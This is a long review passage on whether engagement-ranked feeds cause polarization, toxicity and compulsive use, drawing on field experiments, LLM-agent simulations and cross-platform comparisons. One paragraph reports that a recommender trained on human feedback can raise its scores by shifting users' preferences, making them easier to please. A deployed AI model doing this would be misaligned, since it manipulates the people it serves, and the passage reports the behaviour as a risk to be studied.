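Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators as competing to be recommended. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality and how many tricks (such as clickbait) to put into it. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and refuse any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform recommends the most engaging item the user would accept, and a creator gains only if the platform recommends her item.

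In the model, clickbait and quality rise together. Suppose an item's value to the user is 1 + quality − tricks, its engagement is quality + tricks, and tricks cost nothing to produce. A creator will add tricks until the item's value to the user falls to zero, because the user would refuse anything lower. An item with a quality of 4 can carry 5 units of tricks, while one with no quality can carry only 1. The higher-quality item wins with an engagement of 9 against 1, but its value to the user is still zero. Investing in quality therefore lets creators add more tricks but leaves the user no better off.

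If the platform picked items at random, creators would have no reason to invest in either. Users would get plain items worth 1 each, which is more than they get from the engagement contest. Immorlica and her co-authors prove that in their general model, too, users can be worse off under engagement ranking than under random recommendations. They also show that once creators have adapted, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.

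More surprisingly, they also find that making tricks require more effort can lower the average quality of what people consume. One explanation is that creators will put only so much effort into winning a recommendation, so more effort on tricks leaves less for quality. But higher quality doesn't necessarily make users happier, as the simple case shows.

The researchers found the predicted link between quality and tricks in a Twitter dataset. But their model assumes that users can judge an item perfectly before opening it, which real clickbait prevents. The model's ranking by quality is also an ideal, since a platform often can't observe quality.

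Field evidence suggests that people adapt to rewards. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People who got more likes and retweets than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later. Users in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to this feedback and seemed to follow the local norm instead. Likes come from other people and also exist in chronological feeds, so the study shows that an audience's feedback can change what people write. Ranking contributes by determining how large an audience each tweet gets.

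Reactions to Facebook's 2018 change, which gave comments and reshares much more weight, come closer to testing how the ranking objective affects what people post. In internal documents reported by Hagey and Horwitz, a Polish party estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing well while BuzzFeed's material on animals and self-care struggled. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own choices, and there was no comparison group of publishers under the old formula. But Facebook's own data scientists had also identified an incentive to post negative or divisive material.

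### What another objective would leave in place

The objective probably affects creators' behaviour more than users'. When Facebook changed what it rewarded, publishers had a reason to change what they made, although they faced the same users and much the same interface. A different objective would also encourage different ways of gaming it, as Goodhart's law predicts.

The feedback loop, by contrast, would remain under any objective that a system learns to meet from people's reactions to what it shows them. Ranking by survey answers wouldn't remove it, because the system would collect answers only about posts it had shown. The system could also improve its scores by making people easier to please. Krueger and his co-authors warn that this can happen whenever a system trains on human feedback. In their news simulation, the recommender changed its readers even though it was scored only on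 how well it predicted clicks and had no engagement target.

How strongly a system exploits its influence depends partly on how engineers train it and the period over which they reward it. A company could keep predicted engagement as its objective and still reduce the risk by optimising only for the user's next response. Switching to a satisfaction score could increase the risk if the company optimised that score over a year. The company could also show some items at random, which would reduce engagement but give the model evidence about interests it had stopped testing.

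Audits using bots on TikTok have measured narrower exposure directly, but the claim that recommenders change what people want to watch still rests mainly on theory and simulated users. Testing it would require following real people's tastes for months under different rankings, and a small experiment would still miss any effect that comes from creators changing what they make.

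## Field experiments that change the ranking and keep the platform

Field experiments on ranking change the feeds of randomly chosen users and leave the rest of the platform unchanged, so they are the most direct test of the claim that the ranking objective causes the harm. The 2023 audit of Twitter users' feeds could show which posts a ranking selects, but not how reading them for weeks affects people.

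Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, which is dislike of people on the other political side rather than disagreement with them on policy. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which participants rate their feelings toward a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Researchers have changed people's feeds in several ways. Meta changed feeds on its own servers for academics. On X, a team paid people to stay on one of the app's two tabs. Other teams asked volunteers to install a browser extension that intercepts posts before they appear, sends them to the researchers' server for reordering and displays the result. In the most careful versions, the control group's posts also go through the server but are returned unchanged, so both groups wait equally long.

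### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election campaign, Andy Guess of Princeton University and his co-authors worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting users from the ranked feed to a reverse-chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active there. On both platforms they saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

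Users given the chronological feed showed no detectable change in polarization or political attitudes. They also used the platforms less, which could have reduced any harm by itself, so the null result reflects the combined effect of the new order and the reduced use. The chronological feed contained less incivility but more unreliable material than the ranked one, and these two changes may have had opposing effects.

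The experiment was part of a larger collaboration between Meta and independent academics, which published its first four papers together in 2023. Garcia (2023) wrote in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the results showed the limits of changing news-feed algorithms as a way to depolarize people.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

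Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately. Guess and his co-authors had tested only the effect of switching it off.

Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed shifted views 0.12 standard deviations (SD) in a conservative direction on an index of policy and current affairs. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41% were hostile to the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33%. Switching also raised engagement by 0.14 SD but didn't change affective polarization or party loyalty.

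Switching off the ranked feed did not reverse any of these effects. Among the 3,759 people who had used it, those who moved to the chronological feed differed from the rest by only 0.02 SD on the same index, and no individual attitude changed significantly. Their engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which was not quite statistically significant. The group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result.

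Gauthier and his co-authors attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed (27% against 22%) and far fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%). Participants who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that these participants' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Because posts from followed accounts keep arriving whatever the order of the feed, someone who turns off the ranked feed after years of use still has the network that the algorithm helped her build.

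This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X than those on the default. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the result, but the groups may also have differed in ways no survey recorded, such as how much they like to control what they see. The shift is also evidence of influence rather than harm, since a reader who becomes more conservative after meeting new arguments isn't necessarily worse off. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, who were already more open to those arguments.

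### Reranking hostile posts on X

Turning off an algorithm changes many things about a feed at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only how X's ranking treated one kind of post. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants saw.

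The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Americans completed it. It began with three days of normal use, followed by seven days of changed feeds. For some participants, the browser extension pushed all hostile posts far down the "For You" feed, which reduced the number they saw by 91%. For others, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched their own politics, which increased the number by 23%. Each group had its own control group.

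Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party at the end of the week (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Short surveys inside the feed showed similar changes in warmth. In the same surveys, seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by about 5 points on a 100-point scale and sadness by nearly 4, and seeing more raised both by similar amounts. The effects on mood had disappeared by the final survey. Three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

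Oddly, adding 23% more hostile posts had as large an effect as removing 91% of them. People may have noticed added posts more than missing ones, or the true effects may differ and the estimates may be too imprecise to show it, since both intervals come close to zero.

Showing people fewer or more hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on posting, replying, time on X or any other measure of use. People shown fewer reshared 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in their control group, and people shown more reshared 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in theirs. The experiment was too small to show whether these differences are real, so it doesn't rule out an effect on use. A platform would take differences of this size seriously if it found them in a test with millions of users.

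Piccardi and his co-authors also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. On their data, ranking by engagement would favour hostile political posts only because they are political.

### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the independent experiments, tested five ranking algorithms at once. Three came from a competition organised by Jonathan Stray, in which researchers proposed new algorithms and a panel of academics judged them. The research team chose the other two. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample was 9,386 Americans who kept the extension for at least a week.

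Each ranker worked on the first few dozen posts that a platform served:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and moved down insults, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar material.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that cut across party lines, such as one by a conservative in favour of abortion rights.
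- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of a user's feed.

The following table shows the effects compared with the control group. The polarization index combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The experience index combines questions about whether people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection or seen anything harmful. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

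| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
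| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five rankers reduced polarization slightly, by an average of 0.027 SD, which is roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarization to the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own side and the other side averaged about 40 degrees, and it shrank by 1.5. The change on the index is statistically significant, but the change in degrees alone falls just short. The researchers also preregistered about ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for testing that many would leave the polarization result short of significance too. It is some reassurance that all five estimates point the same way.

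Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi's team found and suggest that the result is replicating. But Piccardi's team measured warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Part of that change comes from people cooling towards their own party. When Stray's team analysed the two components separately, neither change was significant.

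The differences between rankers should also be read with caution. Promoting constructive posts worked better when the ranker also demoted toxic ones, but the two bridging rankers did not differ significantly from each other. Add News did best, although its designers meant it to improve knowledge of the news, which it didn't. It also worsened people's experience of the platforms, as did Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds, but so did Diverse Approval, which did not cause a similar decline. None of the rankers had a significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

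According to its subtitle, the study reduced polarization "without sacrificing engagement". The results for individual rankers support this better on X than on Facebook. Participants spent an average of only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook on their computers, and that time fell by 5% to 8% under four of the rankers. By comparison, YouTube's managers accepted a temporary 0.5% drop in watch time when they demoted tabloid-style videos. On X, where the average was about 3 minutes, time rose by 0.48 minutes (16%) under one ranker and fell by 17% under Diverse Approval.

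The headline figures for time, which include a gain of 0.32 minutes a day on X, are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers combined. A simple average of all five rankers gives a gain of 0.13 minutes. The gain on X still suggests that X's ranking was not already maximizing these users' desktop time, and that a company can sometimes reduce hostility and increase time spent on its platform.

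### Hiding toxic posts

A reranked feed still contains hostile posts for anyone who scrolls far enough. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a Google classifier predicted that more than a third of readers would call them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. The extension hid nothing for half of the control group and a similar share of posts at random for the other half. The filter cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.8% to almost nothing.

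After six weeks, the people with the filter had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. The combined index rose by 0.15 SD, equal to 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and one point on a 27-point depression scale. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points relative to the control group. At the start, 31% of the sample had symptoms above that threshold. Random hiding had no such effect, so the cause wasn't a shorter or disrupted feed.

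The researchers' explanation is that toxic posts often come from people users know or from their own political side, so hiding these posts removes signs of what friends care about along with the hostility. Participants with the filter felt lonelier by 0.34 SD. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts by personal acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where most content comes from strangers with a shared interest.

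The result held in two waves, one during the 2024 election campaign and one in mid-2025, but it comes from only 664 people. Another 730 enrolled but dropped out or recorded no activity, at similar rates in every group. The result also differs from those of the other experiments. The ranker that demoted toxic posts in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge left well-being unchanged, with a margin of error of about 0.05 SD, and Piccardi's participants felt less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts. Demoting a friend's angry post may be harmless even if deleting it is not, or feelings in the moment may differ from symptoms over weeks. Another team would need to replicate the experiment before anyone could conclude that toxicity protects mental health.

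An earlier field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and other co-authors measured engagement, which this study did not. Stray and colleagues cite that experiment as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement. If so, a company that filters such content loses some user activity.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment on the Indian platform ShareChat that shows why activity and harm are hard to separate. Users whose feed ranking was changed shared fewer toxic posts, mostly because they viewed fewer posts in total and so had less to share, and partly because they became less likely to share toxic material. Sharing of harmless "good morning" greetings, a popular genre on the platform, followed a similar pattern. This suggests that the change made the feed less attractive in general and did little to alter people's taste for toxic posts. A count of toxic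 shares alone would have made the change look successful at reducing hostility.

In the paper's model, the outcome also depends on how easily users' behaviour follows what they see. If users were completely malleable, the same change would have increased the number of toxic posts among those who had previously shown little interest in them.

### Why some experiments find effects and others don't

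The main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Participants and length | Change | Effect on attitudes or health | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 US election | Ranked to chronological | None detected | Substantially less time and activity |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 1,206 X users, 7 weeks, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 0.12 SD more conservative; no change in polarization | +0.14 SD |
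| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | 3,759 X users, 7 weeks, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | None detected | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 X users, 7 days of treatment, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down | 2.1 degrees warmer to other party | Not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 X users, 7 days of treatment, 2024 | Hostile posts added | 2.5 degrees colder to other party | Not significant |
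| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, 6 months, 2024–25 | Five new rankers | Polarization down 0.027 SD; experience down 0.038 SD | Less time on Facebook under three rankers; on X, more under two and less under one |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, 6 weeks, 2024 and 2025 | Toxic posts hidden | Anxiety and depression symptoms up 0.15 SD | Not measured |

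The Meta study and the reranking experiments tested different changes, so their results are compatible. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on affective polarization on Facebook, Instagram or X. Researchers found small effects when they targeted hostile posts or added better ones.

The amount of hostile content removed may account for much of this. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, the chronological feed contained about a quarter fewer hostile tweets than the ranked one, whereas Piccardi's reranking removed 91% of hostile posts. If the effect on warmth were proportional to the share removed, switching to a chronological feed would make people about 0.6 degrees warmer, too little for these experiments to detect reliably. This estimate is crude because the two teams defined hostility differently. In Piccardi's other group, 23% more hostile posts had a large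 effect, which would imply a change of several degrees from switching feeds. Gauthier's experiment should have detected a change that large when participants switched the algorithm on, but it did not.

The starting point also matters, because Guess and his co-authors could only test the effect of leaving a ranked feed after years of using it. If Gauthier's explanation is right, those years had already shaped whom the participants followed, so a null result is weak evidence about the algorithm's earlier effects. However, this explanation helps more with the null result for political opinions than with the one for affective polarization, which didn't change on X when users switched feeds in either direction.

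Critics of the Meta study also argue that it compared chronological order with an unusually restrained algorithm. Around the 2020 election, Meta took temporary measures to limit the spread of false claims, and these changed the ranked feed that the control group saw. The criticism is strongest against the finding that chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content, since the gap might be smaller or even reversed in an ordinary month. It is weaker against the null result for attitudes, although a restrained ranked feed would also leave less harm for a chronological one to undo. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the months when the experiment ran. Gauthier and his co-authors concede that their own study has a similar weakness, because a platform can change its algorithm during an experiment without telling the researchers.

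Meta's academic partners also ran experiments that showed people fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither change affected polarization. These results are as much a problem for critics who blame resharing as for those who blame the ranking, though participants' friends and the authors they read could still reshare as before.

Statistical power explains much of the remaining difference in results. By the 16/d² rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.027 SD with a single survey would take about 22,000 people per group. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge needed fewer because it compared each person's answers with their earlier ones. Even so, no single ranker had enough participants to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.05 SD. Piccardi's experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 degrees, and the changes it found were smaller. Small studies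 that find significant effects tend to overestimate them, so the true effect may be below 2 degrees.

The null results are also imprecise. In Gauthier's experiment, the published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.035 SD in either direction for the effect on polarization when participants switched the algorithm on. That range includes an effect as large as the average in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The comparison is rough because the indices differ, but the experiments are all compatible with the conclusion that changing one person's ranking changes their affective polarization very little within weeks or months, and possibly not at all.

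The effects may also differ by platform. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the rankers started, the reduction in polarization was 0.015 SD and no longer significant. This would fit the null results from Facebook and Instagram, but the estimate from the smaller sample is too imprecise to show that the rankers worked only on X.

### What a browser extension can't change

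The browser extensions worked only on computers, and only for volunteers who installed them. Most people use social media mainly on their phones, where the extensions left participants' feeds unchanged. Stray and his co-authors argue that this makes their estimates too low, which is probably true of the effect on people who see the new ranking on all their devices. But people who use Facebook on a computer may also respond differently from those who use it on a phone.

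The volunteers were unusual in other ways. Of the more than 250,000 people who started the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, about 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Piccardi's team excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% political content, so their results don't apply to users who see almost no politics. All the experiments except the one on ShareChat took place in the United States, where the two-party system makes it easy to ask people about "the other side", and most took place during an election campaign.

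None of these experiments changed what creators produce. A few thousand people with altered feeds are too small an audience for a politician or a publisher to notice, so participants saw a new selection of posts written for the old ranking. Stray and his co-authors expect a platform-wide change to have larger benefits, because less polarized users share posts that are less polarizing and creators would have a reason to be more constructive. Publishers adapted to Facebook's formula after 2018, which supports the second reason. But they might also adapt to a new ranking by learning which insults the classifier misses.

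The extensions also drew most of each feed from the few dozen posts that Facebook, X or Reddit had already picked from an enormous supply, using the platform's own predictions and weights. Some rankers inserted posts from elsewhere. A platform that adopted a different objective could apply it from the first stage of selection, for every user and on every device, but no published experiment has tested that.

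## Harms that persist without an engagement ranking

If engagement objectives cause the harms that critics attribute to feeds, those harms should be milder on platforms without such objectives. Researchers have tested this by building simulated platforms and by studying services that never ranked posts by predicted engagement.

### A platform populated by language models

Larooij and Törnberg simulated a small version of Twitter with 500 users, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a persona based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The persona included age, income, religion, party and interests, and a language model added an occupation and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline, repost something from their timeline or follow another user. The timeline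 held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five widely reposted ones from strangers.

The agents sorted themselves by party. The researchers measured this with the E–I index, which subtracts the links within parties from the links between them and divides by the total, so −1 means that nobody follows anyone from another party. The index averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 8% of links crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of agents had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts.

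The third problem was much weaker. More partisan agents had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly more reposts (0.09). Partisanship therefore accounted for only about 1% of the variation in either, and in one of the five runs its correlation with followers was close to zero.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, in more extreme forms than a company would adopt. The first four affected only the five posts from strangers. The table gives inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent has the same number of followers and close to 1 when one agent has nearly all of them.

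| Change | Main effects |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | Follower inequality fell from 0.83 to 0.51; party sorting did not fall; partisan agents gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Inequality fell by less; no measurable effect on sorting or partisan influence |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little effect on anything |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | Party sorting eased from −0.84 to −0.74; partisan influence fell substantially; inequality rose slightly |
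| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect on the three problems; agents reposted and followed more |
| Hide biographies | Little effect on the three problems |

Because the basic platform favoured widely reposted material, the chronological version is a better test of what remains without a ranking. In that version the most-followed agent had an average of 56 followers, compared with 203 on the basic platform. Ranking by popularity therefore seems to have caused much of the inequality. It did not cause the party sorting, which was just as strong without it.

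### Whether the agents behave like people

The personas included blunt political instructions. An agent might be told that it was a strong Democrat who loved scientists and journalists and hated Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, suspected that language models treat such statements as orders and so portray people as caricatures.

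They reran the simulation ten times, using the feed that favours posts from the other party, and removed the political statements in stages, first the lists of loves and hates, then the party, then the agent's vote in 2020. Removing the statements from the biographies that other agents could see made no significant difference. Removing them from the agents' own instructions significantly increased links between parties and reduced the correlation between partisanship and reposts. These instructions still identified each agent as liberal or conservative.

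Michailidis and Santos cite Twitter data in which 20–33% of links crossed party lines, whereas agents with full personas formed almost no such links. On the E–I index, where −1 means that no links cross party lines, the Twitter figures correspond to −0.60 to −0.34. If the measures are comparable, Larooij and Törnberg's most successful change left their simulated network more divided than Twitter's.

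This criticism, from a workshop paper with preliminary results, weakens the estimates more than the basic idea. Removing the party from an agent's persona was always likely to make the agent less partisan, so the test shows that the wording of the personas matters, but not which wording is realistic. Real Twitter users also mostly follow people on their own side.

Larooij and Törnberg had conceded some of this in their original paper. They described language models as black boxes that may contain biases, and called their findings a starting point for further work. They also repeated the basic simulation with two other language models and found the same patterns, but that doesn't answer an objection to the personas. Each run took several hours, so they could not vary the settings systematically. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues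 for this kind of check and varies settings such as the number of posts in a feed and how much the agents remember.

Other work gives some reason to trust such agents. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, which has a co-author at Meta, placed verified news in the feeds of 13,835 simulated users. The agents engaged with more news, and the effect for a given amount of added news was similar to that in a comparable experiment with people. But predicting whether someone will react to a news post is easier than predicting how a network will grow over thousands of steps.

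### Simulations with simpler rules

Some simulations avoid the problem of making personas realistic by using no language models. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) simulates 2,000 agents, each with one of two fixed opinions, that start scattered at random across 20 groups. Each agent repeatedly meets ten random members of its group. If too few of them agree with it, it moves to another group, chosen at random.

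An agent that leaves only when at most one of the ten agrees with it tolerates eight opponents out of ten. In an evenly mixed group, the chance of drawing a sample that makes it leave is 11/1,024, or about 1%. Over fifty rounds, though, roughly two in five such agents would leave at least once even if every group stayed mixed. Each departure leaves the remaining members of that side slightly more outnumbered, so more of them leave. By the end of the simulation, the groups have separated almost completely, although no agent was seeking others who agreed with it.

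Törnberg then added personalization by making some of the ten encounters always friendly. The groups became less segregated, because agents who met more people they agreed with had less reason to leave. This result depends on the assumption that disagreement drives people out, which Törnberg checked using data from the Reddit forum r/MensRights. Of the users whose language was furthest from the forum's average, 20% stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 13.5% of those closest to it. He notes that unusual language may reflect a different choice of topic rather than disagreement.

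A second simulation varied the structure of the platform and the ranking separately. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, modelled four kinds of platform. In the Reddit-like one, posts travelled through separate communities, and in the TikTok-like one, any post could reach anybody. They ran each with a chronological feed and with one ranked by accumulated likes and shares. They then measured the average quality of the posts agents saw, on a scale from −1 to +1:

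| Platform type | Chronological | Ranked by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok | 0.382 | 0.032 |

On the TikTok-like platform, posts that attracted early likes stayed at the top and crowded out almost everything that came later. Luck largely determined which posts these were, and average quality ranged from −0.243 to +0.439 across ten runs.

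Saeed and colleagues conclude that architecture is a more powerful lever than the algorithm, but their figures also support the reading that the collapse in quality depends on both. With chronological feeds, quality was about the same on all four platforms, so architecture alone made little difference. Quality collapsed only when an open architecture was combined with a popularity ranking, and changing either one would have prevented it. The result for Reddit is also weak evidence, because fewer than 1% of posts in that version were seen by anyone under either ranking. The real TikTok also does not rank by popularity alone.

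### Hostility on services without a ranked feed

Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web, had no algorithm predicting what readers would like. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) compared its archives with those of seven later platforms. They ran about 500 million comments through Google's toxicity classifier and counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6 out of 1. The ranges below cover the topics they sampled on each platform, such as news, politics and vaccines.

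| Platform | Years | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |

Usenet's users were about as rude as those of Facebook and Twitter. Rudeness was most common on Voat and Gab, which did little moderation. On Telegram, a messaging app whose channels show posts in chronological order, the rate was 2% in news channels and 12% in conspiracy channels. The topic and the people it attracts therefore seem to matter a great deal. However, the news channels were Italian and most of the conspiracy channels were English, and the classifier may be inconsistent across the two languages.

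In almost every dataset, longer conversations were more toxic. Avalle and colleagues attribute this partly to disagreement, because longer threads involved people with more varied politics. They see the persistence of such patterns over three decades as a sign of how much human behaviour shapes online discussion.

The comparison doesn't rule out harm from the ranking, because it covers what people wrote, while a ranking determines which of their posts other people see. If long threads are more toxic everywhere, a feed that gives predicted replies a large weight will tend to show the more toxic threads to more people. The platforms also differ in their users, rules and time period, so similar averages could hide opposing effects.

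*Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) followed people who commented on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, users of both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. Wikipedia's editors discuss articles on pages with no engagement-ranked feed, so a change in Wikipedia's own ranking can't explain the reversal there. Wider political conflict might explain it, or habits that people picked up on other platforms, including ranked ones.

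Mastodon is a closer comparison with Twitter, because people post, follow and reshare in the same way but see posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. Its thousands of independent servers exchange posts with each other and with servers running similar software, such as Pleroma. *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues, 2022) examined 9.9 million posts by 117,000 Pleroma users and found that toxic material was common and spread quickly between servers. This shows that hostile posts can spread without an engagement ranking, but they may be less common among ordinary users, because some of these servers attract people banned from larger platforms.

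False rumours also spread through private messaging groups. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues asked some WhatsApp users not to open photos and videos in the app during the last weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. As they report in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025), these users came across fewer of the false rumours circulating at the time. They became no better at telling true claims from false ones, and neither their polarization nor their well-being changed significantly. These null results resemble those from chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, although WhatsApp had no ranking to remove.

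WhatsApp has reduced the spread of messages by limiting forwarding. In April 2020 it stopped people from forwarding a message to more than one chat at once if it had already been forwarded many times. The company said forwards of such messages then fell by 70%.

### What people choose when they search

Comparing what a system shows people with what they then open can help separate its influence from their own tastes. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, did this during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their Google search results, and the researchers also recorded which results the volunteers opened and which websites they visited overall. The 2020 wave included search results from 459 people and browsing histories from 688.

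The researchers scored news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). In 2018, the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 0.062 in the Google results they saw, 0.106 in the results they opened and 0.206 in all their news browsing. In 2020, the gaps were 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134. Differences in age, other personal characteristics and search terms explained most of the small gap in the results they saw.

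People therefore chose more partisan news than Google offered, which resembles the results of bot experiments on YouTube. The strongest evidence is the comparison between results seen and results opened, because both come from the same pages. The figure for overall browsing is harder to interpret, since it includes articles that people may have reached through Facebook or another ranked feed. Search also differs from a feed because users have already said what they are looking for.

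### Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications

The interface may also cause compulsive use. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the last one, so the feed has no end at which to stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user prevents it. Notifications call users back after they have left. All three work whatever order the posts are in. In the model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, infinite scroll and autoplay remove pauses in which a person's reflective self could decide to leave, and notifications start visits the person hadn't planned.

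Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) tested autoplay alone in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*. When they had 76 American Netflix users turn autoplay off, average viewing per day and per session fell significantly. The recommendations stayed the same, so the interface caused the difference. The study was small and did not show whether watching less made people happier.

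Turning off a feature such as notifications can be worse than limiting it. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to receive their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who got them in three batches a day reported better moods, more attention and more control over their phones. Those who got none saw few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

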